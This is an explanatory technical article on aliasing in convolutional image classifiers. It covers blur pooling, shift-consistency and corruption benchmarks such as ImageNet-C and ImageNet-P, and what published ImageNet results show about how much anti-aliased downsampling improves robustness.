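# Anti-aliased downsampling and visual-cortex front ends in image classifiers: effects on robustness to shifts and corruptions

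## Shifts, aliasing and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The usual dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Classifiers have done well on clean photographs of this kind for a decade, but small changes that wouldn't confuse a person, such as a one-pixel shift or a little noise or blur, can change the label. Some engineers address this by training on more varied pictures. Others change the network, for example by filtering out fine detail before the network reduces its resolution, or by placing a fixed model of early primate vision in front of it. To judge either change, a reader needs to know why a one-pixel shift can matter and what robustness scores measure.

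### How a network shrinks a picture

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights, called filters or kernels, across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from each filter form a feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply the same operation to the feature maps of earlier ones. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

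A filter's stride is the number of positions it moves between outputs, so a stride of 2 gives a feature map half as wide and half as high. Pooling also slides a window with a set stride, but it summarises the values in the window with a fixed rule. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains that max pooling keeps the largest value and average pooling takes the mean. Strided convolution and strided pooling are the common forms of downsampling, and their main benefit is that they reduce computation. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) uses a formula in which a layer's computation grows with the square of its output map's width, so halving the width cuts the computation to a quarter.

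A vision transformer does most of its downsampling in its first layer. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector with one learned linear map, the patch embedding. This is equivalent to a convolution whose kernel width and stride both equal the patch width (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025, *Alias-Free ViT*). With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of vectors in a single step.

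### Equivariance, invariance and types of shift

Let $X$ be an image, $S_\delta X$ the same image shifted by $\delta = (\delta_h, \delta_w)$ pixels, and $F$ a network or some part of one. $F$ is shift-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output equally:

$$F(S_\delta X) = S_\delta F(X) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

It is shift-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output alone:

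$$F(S_\delta X) = F(X) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) also defines a weaker property, periodic-N equivariance (or invariance), where the equation holds only when $\delta_h$ and $\delta_w$ are both multiples of $N$.

A classifier needs an output that is invariant to shifts, and it can get one by following equivariant layers $F$ with an invariant final stage $G$, because then $G(F(S_\delta X)) = G(S_\delta F(X)) = G(F(X))$. Many networks already end in global average pooling, which is a suitable $G$ because it replaces each of the last feature maps with its mean, and moving values around a map does not change their mean. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) base their design in *Alias-Free Convnets* on this argument. By the same argument, a convolutional network with stride 1 throughout and global average pooling at the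 end would be shift-invariant, apart from edge effects.

When a convolution's stride is greater than 1, shifting the input does not always shift the output to match. Mouton and colleagues illustrate this by sliding the kernel [1,0,1] along the signal [0,0,0,0,1,2,0,0,0,0]. With stride 1, the output is [0,0,1,2,1,2,0,0], and moving the signal one place to the right moves the output one place to the right. With stride 2, the output is [0,1,1,0]. Moving the signal one place changes this to [0,0,2,2], which is not a shifted copy of the original output. Moving it two places gives [0,0,1,1], which is the original output moved by one. The stride-2 layer is therefore periodic-2, meaning that its output is only guaranteed to shift with the input when the input moves by a multiple of two places.

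Zhang examined a VGG network, an older and simple convolutional design with five stride-2 pooling layers, and found that the period $N$ doubles at each of them, reaching 32 after the last. In two dimensions, shift-equivariance is then guaranteed for only one shift in $N^2$, or one in 1,024.

Experiments differ in what happens at the edge of a shifted picture, and results for one type of shift do not automatically hold for another. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge:

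$$(S_\delta X)_{h,w} = X_{(h-\delta_h)\bmod H,\ (w-\delta_w)\bmod W}$$

for an image of height $H$ and width $W$. No information disappears, so if the network also wraps its convolutions around the edges, any change in its output comes from the network alone. That makes cyclic shifts a clean laboratory test. No camera produces them.

A crop shift moves the crop window over a larger image. The standard ImageNet procedure resizes a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224 by 224 square. Moving that square one pixel to the right drops a column on the left and adds one on the right. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, prefer this test because it imitates a slight turn of a camera. Because the added column contains new information, a network that is perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts may still change its answer. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023)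 describes this loss at the boundaries as a gap between theory and practice.

Cameras also rarely move by a whole number of pixels, as Michaeli and colleagues note. They define a sub-pixel shift by treating the row of pixels $x[n]$ as samples, at spacing $T$, of a smooth continuous signal $z(t)$, so that $x[n] = z(nT)$. The shifted row is then $z(nT + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ can be any real number. Sub-pixel shifts matter inside the network even when the picture moves by whole pixels. After a stride-2 layer, a one-pixel shift of the input should move the feature map by half a position, which has no meaning without this definition.

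### The sampling theorem and two examples

By the sampling theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above $B$, evenly spaced samples taken at a rate of more than $2B$ determine it exactly. A given grid can therefore represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. An image has one sample per pixel, so its limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Keeping only every second pixel lowers the limit to 0.25 cycles per original pixel.

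A full pixel grid can represent a wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel, $x[n] = \cos(2\pi \cdot 0.4\,n)$. Keeping only the even pixels, $n = 2m$, gives the samples $\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.8\,m)$, which equal $\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.2\,m)$ because $m$ is a whole number. These samples (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1) form a wave of 0.2 cycles per sample, which repeats every ten original pixels, although the true wave repeats every two and a half. They are identical to the samples of a real slow wave, an effect called aliasing.

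The alias also moves in the wrong direction and too far. If the original wave shifts one pixel to the right, the kept samples become −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, which is the slow wave moved two samples (four pixels) to the left. A genuine slow wave would have moved half a sample to the right. The same effect in time makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards on film.

Inside a network, max pooling can give a different output when its input shifts by one pixel. In Zhang's example, the input is the signal [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1], and the pooling has a window of 2 and a stride of 2. The windows hold (0,0), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,1), so the output is [0,1,0,1]. If the signal shifts cyclically by one pixel, every window holds one 0 and one 1, so the output is [1,1,1,1]. The mean of the feature map rises from 0.5 to 1, and a global average at the end of the network would pass that change on to the classifier.

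Zhang splits strided max pooling into two steps to show which one breaks shift equivariance. Taking the maximum at every position (stride 1) gives [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1] and is equivariant. Discarding every second value then leaves either the even positions, [0,1,0,1], or the odd ones, [1,1,1,1], depending on the image's position. The dense signal has a mean of 0.75 and includes a component of amplitude 0.25 that alternates in sign from pixel to pixel. This component has a frequency of 0.5 cycles per pixel, twice the highest frequency the coarse grid can represent. Sampling at stride 2 turns it into a constant, −0.25 on the even grid and +0.25 on the odd one. The obvious remedy is to blur the signal between the two steps.

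When a feature map does respect the limit, downsampling is harmless to its average. The proof comes from Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, and it is short. Let $r(x)$ be the map on the fine grid and $x_i$ the positions that survive. If $r$ has no frequencies beyond the limit, a fixed function $B$ fills in the missing values: $r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\,B(x - x_i)$. Summing over all $x$ gives

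$$\sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i), \qquad K = \sum_x B(x - x_i),$$

and $K$ is the same for every $i$. The sum on the left does not change when the picture moves, so the sum over the surviving positions does not change either. The condition fails for sharply tuned features. Azulay and Weiss imagine a filter that responds only when some part of an object sits exactly at its centre. At stride 2 it responds if the part lies on an even pixel and misses it on an odd one.

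In a linear system, one blur before sampling is enough to prevent aliasing. Convolutional networks are nonlinear, and a ReLU can create new high frequencies after the blur has removed the old ones. The sampling theorem is therefore a reason to try blurring in these networks, but it doesn't guarantee that blurring will prevent aliasing.

### How often one pixel changes the answer

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect of one-pixel changes on six trained networks, three from Keras and three from PyTorch. They drew 1,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and changed them in four ways. In the first, the crop protocol, they cut a random square from the photograph, as training does, resized it to 224 by 224, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black background and moved it by one pixel.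 The third filled the background with colours spread from the picture's edge instead of black. The fourth kept the small picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

They did not search for a harmful shift. Each image got one fixed, imperceptible change, and the most affected combinations of network and protocol gave a new label close to 30% of the time. The figures that Azulay and Weiss list for two of the protocols vary a good deal:

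| Network and library | Crop moved one pixel | Small picture on black moved one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

The crop test includes two versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer network that is the usual reference in this field. Their rates differ considerably, so architecture alone does not explain the results. Near-ties between two classes do not explain the flips either. For the Keras ResNet50, the probability of the top class changed by an average of 0.058 in the crop test and 0.093 on the black background, far more than is needed to break a tie.

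Two further experiments connect the instability to downsampling. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the intermediate layers of the pretrained networks. Predictions from the early layers changed after a one-pixel shift less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth as downsampling and nonlinearities accumulated. They also trained two small AlexNet-style networks, one with downsampling and one without, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the network without downsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for image sizes absent from its training. The second experiment isolates the effect of downsampling better, since layers at different depths also differ in other ways. However, removing downsampling requires too much computation at ImageNet resolution.

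Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops need not make a network invariant to shifts of every image. Random crops make a photograph and its one-pixel shift equally likely to appear in training, so the network could in principle learn smooth filters that never alias. But it can also drive its training error to zero by being invariant only to shifts of the training photographs and pictures like them. ImageNet photographs resemble one another because of photographers' habits, an effect they call photographer's bias. For example, nearly every Tibetan terrier photograph in the set is a centred close-up of the face. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand and found that both their positions and the distances between them were tightly clustered.

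Several experiments tested the account's prediction. When pictures were embedded at close to the expected size, about 10% of one-pixel changes altered the label. At around 100 pixels, this rose to about 30% for the more modern networks. Another experiment scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest training images, using features from a late ResNet50 layer. Under the ordinary crop protocol, the label almost never changed for the most typical images but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. On CIFAR-10, training on shrunken and shifted pictures made the network more stable mainly for pictures shrunk and shifted in the same way.

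I don't think the typicality result is purely evidence about learned invariance, because classifiers are also less confident about unusual pictures, and less confident predictions are easier to change.

Azulay and Weiss also checked this and found that one network's confidence predicts how stable the other networks are, but less well than similarity to the training set does. Their explanation still holds, though confidence probably accounts for some of the effect.

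### Consistency and worst-case accuracy

Let $f(X)$ be the top predicted class. Consistency is the share of cases in which two shifted versions of an image receive the same class:

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{X,\delta,\delta'}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(S_\delta X) = f(S_{\delta'} X)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is Zhang's version, with two random shifts. Others compare one random shift with the unshifted picture. Neither needs the true label.

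Worst-case accuracy is stricter. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly at every shift in an allowed set $D$:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{X,y}\Big[\min_{\delta \in D} \mathbf{1}\{f(S_\delta X) = y\}\Big],$$

with $y$ the true label. Shifman and Weiss use a variant that replaces $y$ with the network's own answer to the unshifted picture, so their "adversarial robustness" measures stability only.

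The gap between average and worst-case robustness can be wide. Michaeli and Soudry tested XCiT-Nano, a small transformer with 70.4% clean accuracy. Its prediction stayed the same after a random cyclic shift 83.7% of the time. Its worst-case accuracy over all 169 cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction was 50.9%. The larger XCiT-Small dropped from 82.0% clean accuracy to 70.9% in the worst case.

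Measured robustness to shifts depends on the range of shifts tested. For DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels, Shifman and Weiss report a consistency of 97.6% under one-pixel crop shifts and 95.9% at nine pixels. Over the same increase, the share of images whose predicted label no allowed shift could change fell from 93.5% to 84.2%. A consistency figure means little without its shift type and range, and figures from different papers are seldom comparable.

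In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) ran the same kind of test on models that answer questions about images. They shifted 560 images cyclically by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o changed its answer at least once for 19% of the images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 17%. The answers changed on 8% and 7% of individual shifts, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both.

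### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

To measure robustness to disturbances other than shifts, most work uses two benchmarks built from the ImageNet validation images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced both.

ImageNet-C measures accuracy on damaged pictures. It has 15 corruptions at five severities each:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse.
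- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training networks on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to test them on corruptions they weren't trained on. They allow ordinary cropping and mirroring during training.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide each network's error by AlexNet's. With $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$ of corruption $c$, the corruption error is

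$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

ImageNet-P measures stability. Each image becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames, under one of ten mild perturbations: two kinds of noise, two of blur, snow, brightness, translation, rotation, tilt and scaling. In the translation sequences the picture slides sideways one pixel per frame. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of consecutive frames with different top predictions:

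$$\text{FP}_p = \frac{1}{m(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{f(x_j^{(i)}) \neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big\}.$$

Frames in a noise sequence have no natural order, so each noisy frame is compared with the clean first frame rather than the previous one. For each perturbation, a classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's is its flip rate. The mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations.

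The division is easy to undo. These are values from Hendrycks and Dietterich, with ResNet-50's raw rate worked out from its score:

| Test | AlexNet's raw rate | ResNet-50's score | ResNet-50's raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, errors | 88.6% | CE 80 | 0.80 × 88.6 ≈ 71% |
| Brightness, errors | 56.5% | CE 57 | 0.57 × 56.5 ≈ 32% |
| Translation, flips | 11.01% | flip rate 44 | 0.44 × 11.01 ≈ 4.8% |

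A flip probability of 4.8% means about one and a half label changes over a sequence of 30 one-pixel steps. The table also shows that one point of CE represents 0.89 percentage points of error on Gaussian noise but only 0.57 on brightness, so the normalised average gives extra weight to gains on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Zhang reports both normalised and raw figures, and confusing the two would make a modest difference between papers look very large. The standard ResNet-50 has a normalised mCE of 76.4 and a raw mean error of 60.6%, while its mFR is 58.0 normalised and 7.9% raw.

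A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate overall, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, this gives (71 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or about 104 on the scale where AlexNet scores 100. Over all 15 corruptions, its relative mCE is 105.0 and its mCE is 76.7. ResNet-50 therefore makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more. Relative mCE is also worth checking for any architectural change that raises clean accuracy.

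A model with more stable predictions can also be less accurate under corruption. VGG-19 does much worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 88.9, but its predictions flip slightly less often under translation, with a flip rate of 41 compared with 44 for ResNet-50.

### Perfect stability with no accuracy

A classifier that labels every picture "goldfish" scores well on some robustness measures, even though its accuracy on ImageNet is only 0.1%. Its consistency is 100% for any type and range of shift, its mFR is zero, and its relative mCE is also zero because corruption doesn't change its accuracy. It scores badly on worst-case accuracy, which is also 0.1%, and on mCE, which is about 129 when its 99.9% error on every corruption is divided by AlexNet's errors and averaged.

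Real networks can move partway towards this. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) distinguish accuracy, which measures agreement with the true label, from consistency, which measures a model's agreement with itself. On a set of retinal scans, they found models whose consistency far exceeded their accuracy, with many predictions both stable and wrong. Correcting for a difference in class frequencies between the training and test sets closed about 40% of the gap.

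Stability is still some evidence of correctness. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that vision-language models were right much more often on images where their answers were stable. But Kalita and Singh found that, on clean images, a model's own confidence detected errors better than a consistency score did in every family of models they tried.

They also prove an inequality that helps in reading consistency scores. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and let $\Delta$ be the vector of changes that a disturbance makes to all the class scores. The label can flip only if

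$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2.$$

A network can therefore become more consistent in two ways. Its class scores can change less when the image shifts, which is the aim of filtering before downsampling, or its margins can grow while the scores change as much as before. Better training or a larger network might increase the margins without affecting aliasing, and a consistency score alone is not enough to determine which change occurred.

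## Blur pooling and its measured effects

Zhang's 2019 paper turned filtering before downsampling into a standard network component called blur pooling. Low-pass filtering, which keeps slow variation across an image and removes fast variation, was already textbook practice in signal processing. Early convolutional networks used a weak form of it, average pooling, which blurs and then subsamples. Max pooling later replaced average pooling because it gave better accuracy, and researchers came to treat the two as competing alternatives. Zhang observed that a network can combine max pooling with blurring.

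### Where the blur goes

Of the two steps in strided max pooling, only the subsampling breaks shift equivariance, so Zhang puts a blur directly before it:

$$\text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Max}_k \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Subsample}_s \circ \text{Blur}_m \circ \text{Max}_k.$$

The operations run from right to left, with $k$ the width of the pooling window, $m$ the width of the blur and $s$ the stride. In code, the blur and the subsampling form one operation, BlurPool, which computes only the blurred values that survive. It has fixed weights and nothing to learn. The same recipe covers the other common downsampling layers:

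| Original layer | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Max pooling, stride 2 | Max pooling with stride 1, then BlurPool with stride 2 |
| Convolution with stride 2, then ReLU | Convolution with stride 1, then ReLU, then BlurPool with stride 2 |
| Average pooling, stride 2 | BlurPool with stride 2 |

For the strided convolution, the blur has to come after the ReLU because the ReLU adds high frequencies. Average pooling over two positions is already a blur with weights [1,1], so the only change there is a wider filter.

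In Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments with a seven-weight filter, blurring before the maximum instead of after it lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 92.6% and consistency from 98.8% to 98.6%. Letting training adjust the weights of a five-weight filter left accuracy about the same but lowered consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training loss penalizes wrong labels but not instability, so an adjustable blur can drift towards a worse low-pass filter.

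Running a layer at stride 1 instead of stride 2 quadruples the number of positions it computes. This adds little computation for pooling but a lot for convolution, especially at the start of a network, where the maps are largest. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times: in its first convolution, in one max pooling layer and in three later convolutions. Zhang left the first convolution unchanged because at stride 1 it would produce 224 by 224 maps instead of 112 by 112. *Antialiased CNNs*, the PyPI page for Zhang's code, gives memory and running time as the reasons for skipping the highest resolution. The "anti-aliased" ResNet-50 therefore still has one unfiltered downsampling step, in the layer that handles the finest detail in the image.

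The filtered steps add little running time. On a VGG-13 network with CIFAR-10 images, taking the maximum at every position added 3.0%, and blurring with three, five or seven weights added another 5.5%, 7.6% or 9.3%, respectively.

### The eight-number example with a blur

In the earlier example, strided max pooling turned [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1] into [0,1,0,1], or into [1,1,1,1] after a one-pixel shift.

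With blur pooling, the dense maximum [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1] is the same as before. The filter [1,2,1], divided by 4 so that its weights sum to one, then replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The signal wraps around, so the first position becomes 0.25 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.5. The full result is

$$[.5,\ .75,\ 1,\ .75,\ .5,\ .75,\ 1,\ .75].$$

Keeping the even positions gives [.5,1,.5,1], and keeping the odd ones gives [.75,.75,.75,.75]. Both have a mean of 0.75, the same as the dense signal. Without the blur, the two means were 0.5 and 1. A global average placed directly after this layer would therefore return the same value however the input was shifted.

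The two outputs still have different patterns of values, though. The dense maximum is the sum of a constant 0.75, the component of amplitude 0.25 that alternates from pixel to pixel, and a wave of amplitude 0.5 at 0.25 cycles per pixel. The filter removes the alternating component and halves the wave's amplitude. The even positions then sample the wave at its peaks and troughs, while the odd positions sample it where it crosses zero. If a later layer subtracts 0.75 and applies a ReLU, the even grid gives [0,.25,0,.25] and the odd grid gives only zeros, so the means differ again.

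### What each filter suppresses

Zhang tests the filters Rect-2 ([1,1]), Tri-3 ([1,2,1]) and Bin-5 ([1,4,6,4,1]) on ImageNet. All three are binomial filters, whose weights are rows of Pascal's triangle and come from repeatedly convolving [1,1] with itself. For images, the filter is the outer product of the row with itself, so [1,2,1] becomes a 3 by 3 grid of weights that sum to 16 before normalisation.

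To find out what [1,2,1]/4 does to a given frequency, feed it the wave $x[n] = \cos(\omega n)$, where $\omega = 2\pi f$ and $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. The output is

$$y[n] = \tfrac14\cos(\omega(n-1)) + \tfrac12\cos(\omega n) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(n+1)).$$

The two outer cosines add up to $2\cos\omega\,\cos(\omega n)$ before the factor of a quarter, so

$$y[n] = \frac{1+\cos\omega}{2}\,\cos(\omega n).$$

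The wave keeps its frequency and position, and its amplitude is multiplied by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$. This factor is the filter's gain. MIT's *Blur Filters*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, gives the same formula without the division by 4. Since [1,4,6,4,1] is [1,2,1] convolved with itself, its gain is the square of this one. The gain of [1,1] is $\cos(\omega/2)$, the square root. The table gives the share of a wave's amplitude that gets through each filter:

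| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | [1,1] | [1,2,1] | [1,4,6,4,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ideal filter would have a gain of 1 below 0.25 cycles per sample, the limit of the stride-2 grid, and 0 above it, but it would need an infinitely long kernel. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes the ideal filter as requiring too much computation and uses short binomial filters instead.

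Short filters have a gradual slope instead of a sharp edge, and widening them lowers the gain along the whole slope. After subsampling, a wave at 0.4 becomes a false wave at 0.1 and mixes with any genuine detail there. Genuine detail comes through about nine times as strongly as the alias with [1,2,1] and about ninety times as strongly with [1,4,6,4,1], which removes another 9% of the genuine detail. That is a good tradeoff, but it gets worse nearer the coarse grid's limit. Waves at 0.3 alias onto 0.2, and [1,4,6,4,1] lets through 12% of the false wave while removing 57% of the genuine detail at 0.2, which the coarse grid could have represented. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical gains multiply, so a diagonal texture with a frequency of 0.2 in both directions keeps only 18% of its amplitude.

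All three filters remove the frequency 0.5 completely. At stride 2, this is the only frequency that turns into a constant, so only it can alter the mean of the surviving values. Removing it makes the mean exactly the same on the even and odd grids, as in the eight-number example. By contrast, MIT's chapter shows that the normalised box filter [1,1,1] passes this frequency at a third of its strength, and that a sampled Gaussian also leaves some of it.

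Zhang later added a four-weight filter, [1,3,3,1], to keep downsampled feature maps centred. An odd-length filter with stride 2 centres its outputs on pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on. On a map 128 pixels wide, the midpoint of those outputs is half a pixel left of the map's centre, and this offset accumulates over several layers. A four-weight filter avoids this by centring each output between two pixels.

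### Consistency and accuracy on ImageNet

Zhang trained blurred versions of nine networks with PyTorch's standard schedules and compared them with PyTorch's published weights. These are the ResNet-50 results, with consistency measured on crop shifts and the flip rate in raw form:

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Flip rate on ImageNet-P | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 89.2% | 7.92% | 76.4 |
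| [1,1] | 76.8% | 90.0% | 7.7% | 75.2 |
| [1,2,1] | 76.8% | 90.9% | 7.05% | 73.7 |
| [1,4,6,4,1] | 77.0% | 91.3% | 6.90% | 73.4 |

Consistency rises by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points, and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9. With the widest filter, the share of image pairs that receive different labels falls by about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.7%. By comparison, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raises consistency by only 0.6 points but accuracy by 1.2.

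The accuracy gain was surprising because blurring discards information. Zhang describes the effect as regularisation, a constraint that helps a network generalise. Wider filters gave higher consistency in all nine networks. Accuracy did not consistently rise with filter width, and each of the three filters gave the highest accuracy in three networks. With the widest filter, the consistency gain ranged from 1.3 points for MobileNetV2 to 4.3 for AlexNet.

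Published weights are not a perfect baseline, because details of training can differ. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, trained ResNet-101 with and without Zhang's blur under identical settings:

| ResNet-101 | Zhang: accuracy | Zhang: consistency | Zou and colleagues: accuracy | Zou and colleagues: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 77.4% | 89.8% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
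| 3 by 3 blur | 78.1% | 91.6% | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| 5 by 5 blur | 77.9% | 91.7% | 77.7% | 91.8% |

The blurred networks are almost equally consistent in both experiments, but the ordinary network is more consistent in one of them, which reduces the consistency gains from 1.8 and 1.9 points to 1.0 and 1.2. The narrow filter still improves accuracy by 0.7 points over this better baseline, but the wide filter no longer does. Blurring seems to improve this network's consistency by about a point. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, particularly as each figure comes from a single training run.

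Zou and colleagues think the wide filter blurs too much. A noisy background needs strong smoothing and the edges of an object need very little, but blur pooling applies the same filter at every position in every feature map. Their results on frames from ImageNet VID, a video dataset the networks were not trained on, fit this view. Accuracy was 67.6% without blur, 68.8% with the 3 by 3 filter and 67.0% with the 5 by 5 filter.

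A later release of Zhang's code has higher figures. Socket's *antialiased-cnns*, a copy of the release's documentation, lists 23 networks, all more accurate and more consistent than their baselines. Its ResNet-50 reaches 77.4% accuracy and 91.3% consistency. But these models start from the baseline's trained weights and train further, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the extra training.

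Consistency can also rise because a network's margins grow, as the previous section noted, but Zhang has some evidence that blurring affects the feature maps themselves. In a VGG-13 network trained on CIFAR-10, he compared the feature map of a shifted image with the shifted feature map of the original. The two diverged sharply at each pooling layer in the ordinary network, but stayed much closer throughout the network with blur pooling. This comparison doesn't depend on margins, although it doesn't rule out that margins also grew on ImageNet.

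### Which corruptions improve

The fall in mCE from 76.4 to 73.4 corresponds to a fall in raw error from 60.6% to 58.1%. Averaging Zhang's raw errors for ResNet-50 within each group of corruptions shows where it comes from:

| Corruption group | No blur | [1,4,6,4,1] | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 71.3% | 66.9% | −4.4 |
| Blur (4 types) | 65.0% | 63.6% | −1.4 |
| Weather (4 types) | 54.1% | 52.5% | −1.6 |
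| Digital (4 types) | 54.5% | 51.8% | −2.7 |

Within the digital group, the classifier improves by 4.4 points on pixelation, 3.5 on JPEG compression and 3.1 on contrast, but not at all on elastic distortion. The three noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all add fine-grained patterns to a picture, make up a third of the benchmark but account for 58% of the total reduction in error.

This is roughly what one would expect if the blurs average away spurious detail, but two results fit less well. On all three kinds of noise, the network with the narrower [1,2,1] filter makes slightly fewer errors than the one with [1,4,6,4,1], by 0.3 to 0.7 points, although the wider filter suppresses high frequencies far more strongly. Errors also fall on images that are already blurred and have little fine detail left to remove, by 2.7 points for zoom blur and 2.0 for frosted glass, though they rise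 by 0.2 points for motion blur.

Some of the improvement on corrupted images reflects higher clean accuracy. Clean error fell by 0.9 points and corrupted error by 2.4, so the gap between the two narrowed by about 1.5 points. Error on images with the brightness corruption fell by only 0.5 points, less than on clean images.

On ImageNet-P, the average raw flip rate fell by 13%. Flips under translation, which the method is meant to reduce, fell the most, by 22%, from 4.86% to 3.78% of consecutive frames. Flips fell by about 17% each under rotation and scaling, 14% under tilt, and about 12% under the two types of noise. They increased only under brightness changes, by 4%. Even at the lower rate, the predicted label changes about once when an image slides sideways for 30 frames.

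### Azulay and Weiss test the blurred networks

In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss accepted that blur pooling makes networks much more stable on CIFAR-10 but pointed out that the improvement on ImageNet is far smaller. They then ran their own one-pixel tests on versions of three ImageNet networks that use blur pooling with the [1,4,6,4,1] filter.

When Azulay and Weiss placed small pictures on a larger background, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' label about 15% of the time. Under the ordinary crop protocol, stability again depended on typicality. The blurred networks were stable on photographs resembling the training set, but the chance of a new label reached 20% for the least typical photographs. Azulay and Weiss concluded that anti-aliasing is only a partial solution, because an invariant network would be stable on any picture.

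The two papers largely agree on the numbers but interpret them differently. The ordinary PyTorch networks changed their labels 18 to 20% of the time when shown small pictures on a black background. A rate of about 15% would be a reduction of around a fifth, close to Zhang's own figures for consistency and translation flips. Zhang sees a change that adds little computation and improves almost everything a little, whereas Azulay and Weiss asked whether it solves the problem, which it doesn't.

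They also think full invariance would probably have a drawback. Because of photographer's bias, an object's position carries some information about the label, and a fully invariant network cannot use it.

### Why a blur before every stride is not enough

Azulay and Weiss attribute the shift sensitivity that remains after blurring to the nonlinearities. Their example compares a single spike, (0,0,0,1,0,0,0), with the same spike one place to the left, (0,0,1,0,0,0,0). The unnormalised filter [1,4,6,4,1] turns these into (0,1,4,6,4,1,0) and (1,4,6,4,1,0,0). Keeping every second value gives (0,4,4,0) and (1,6,1,0). Both sum to 8, so the blur has kept the total the same despite the shift. If the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the signals become (0,0,0,0) and (0,1,0,0). Their sums are now 0 and 1, and the feature remains in only one of them.

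Azulay and Weiss show that even the ideal low-pass filter would not help. It turns the spike into an infinitely long ripple. After subsampling, one version has a single value of 1 at its centre, and the other has two central values of about 0.64 with smaller ripples around them. Their sums are again equal, but any threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the central value in the first and removes every value in the second.

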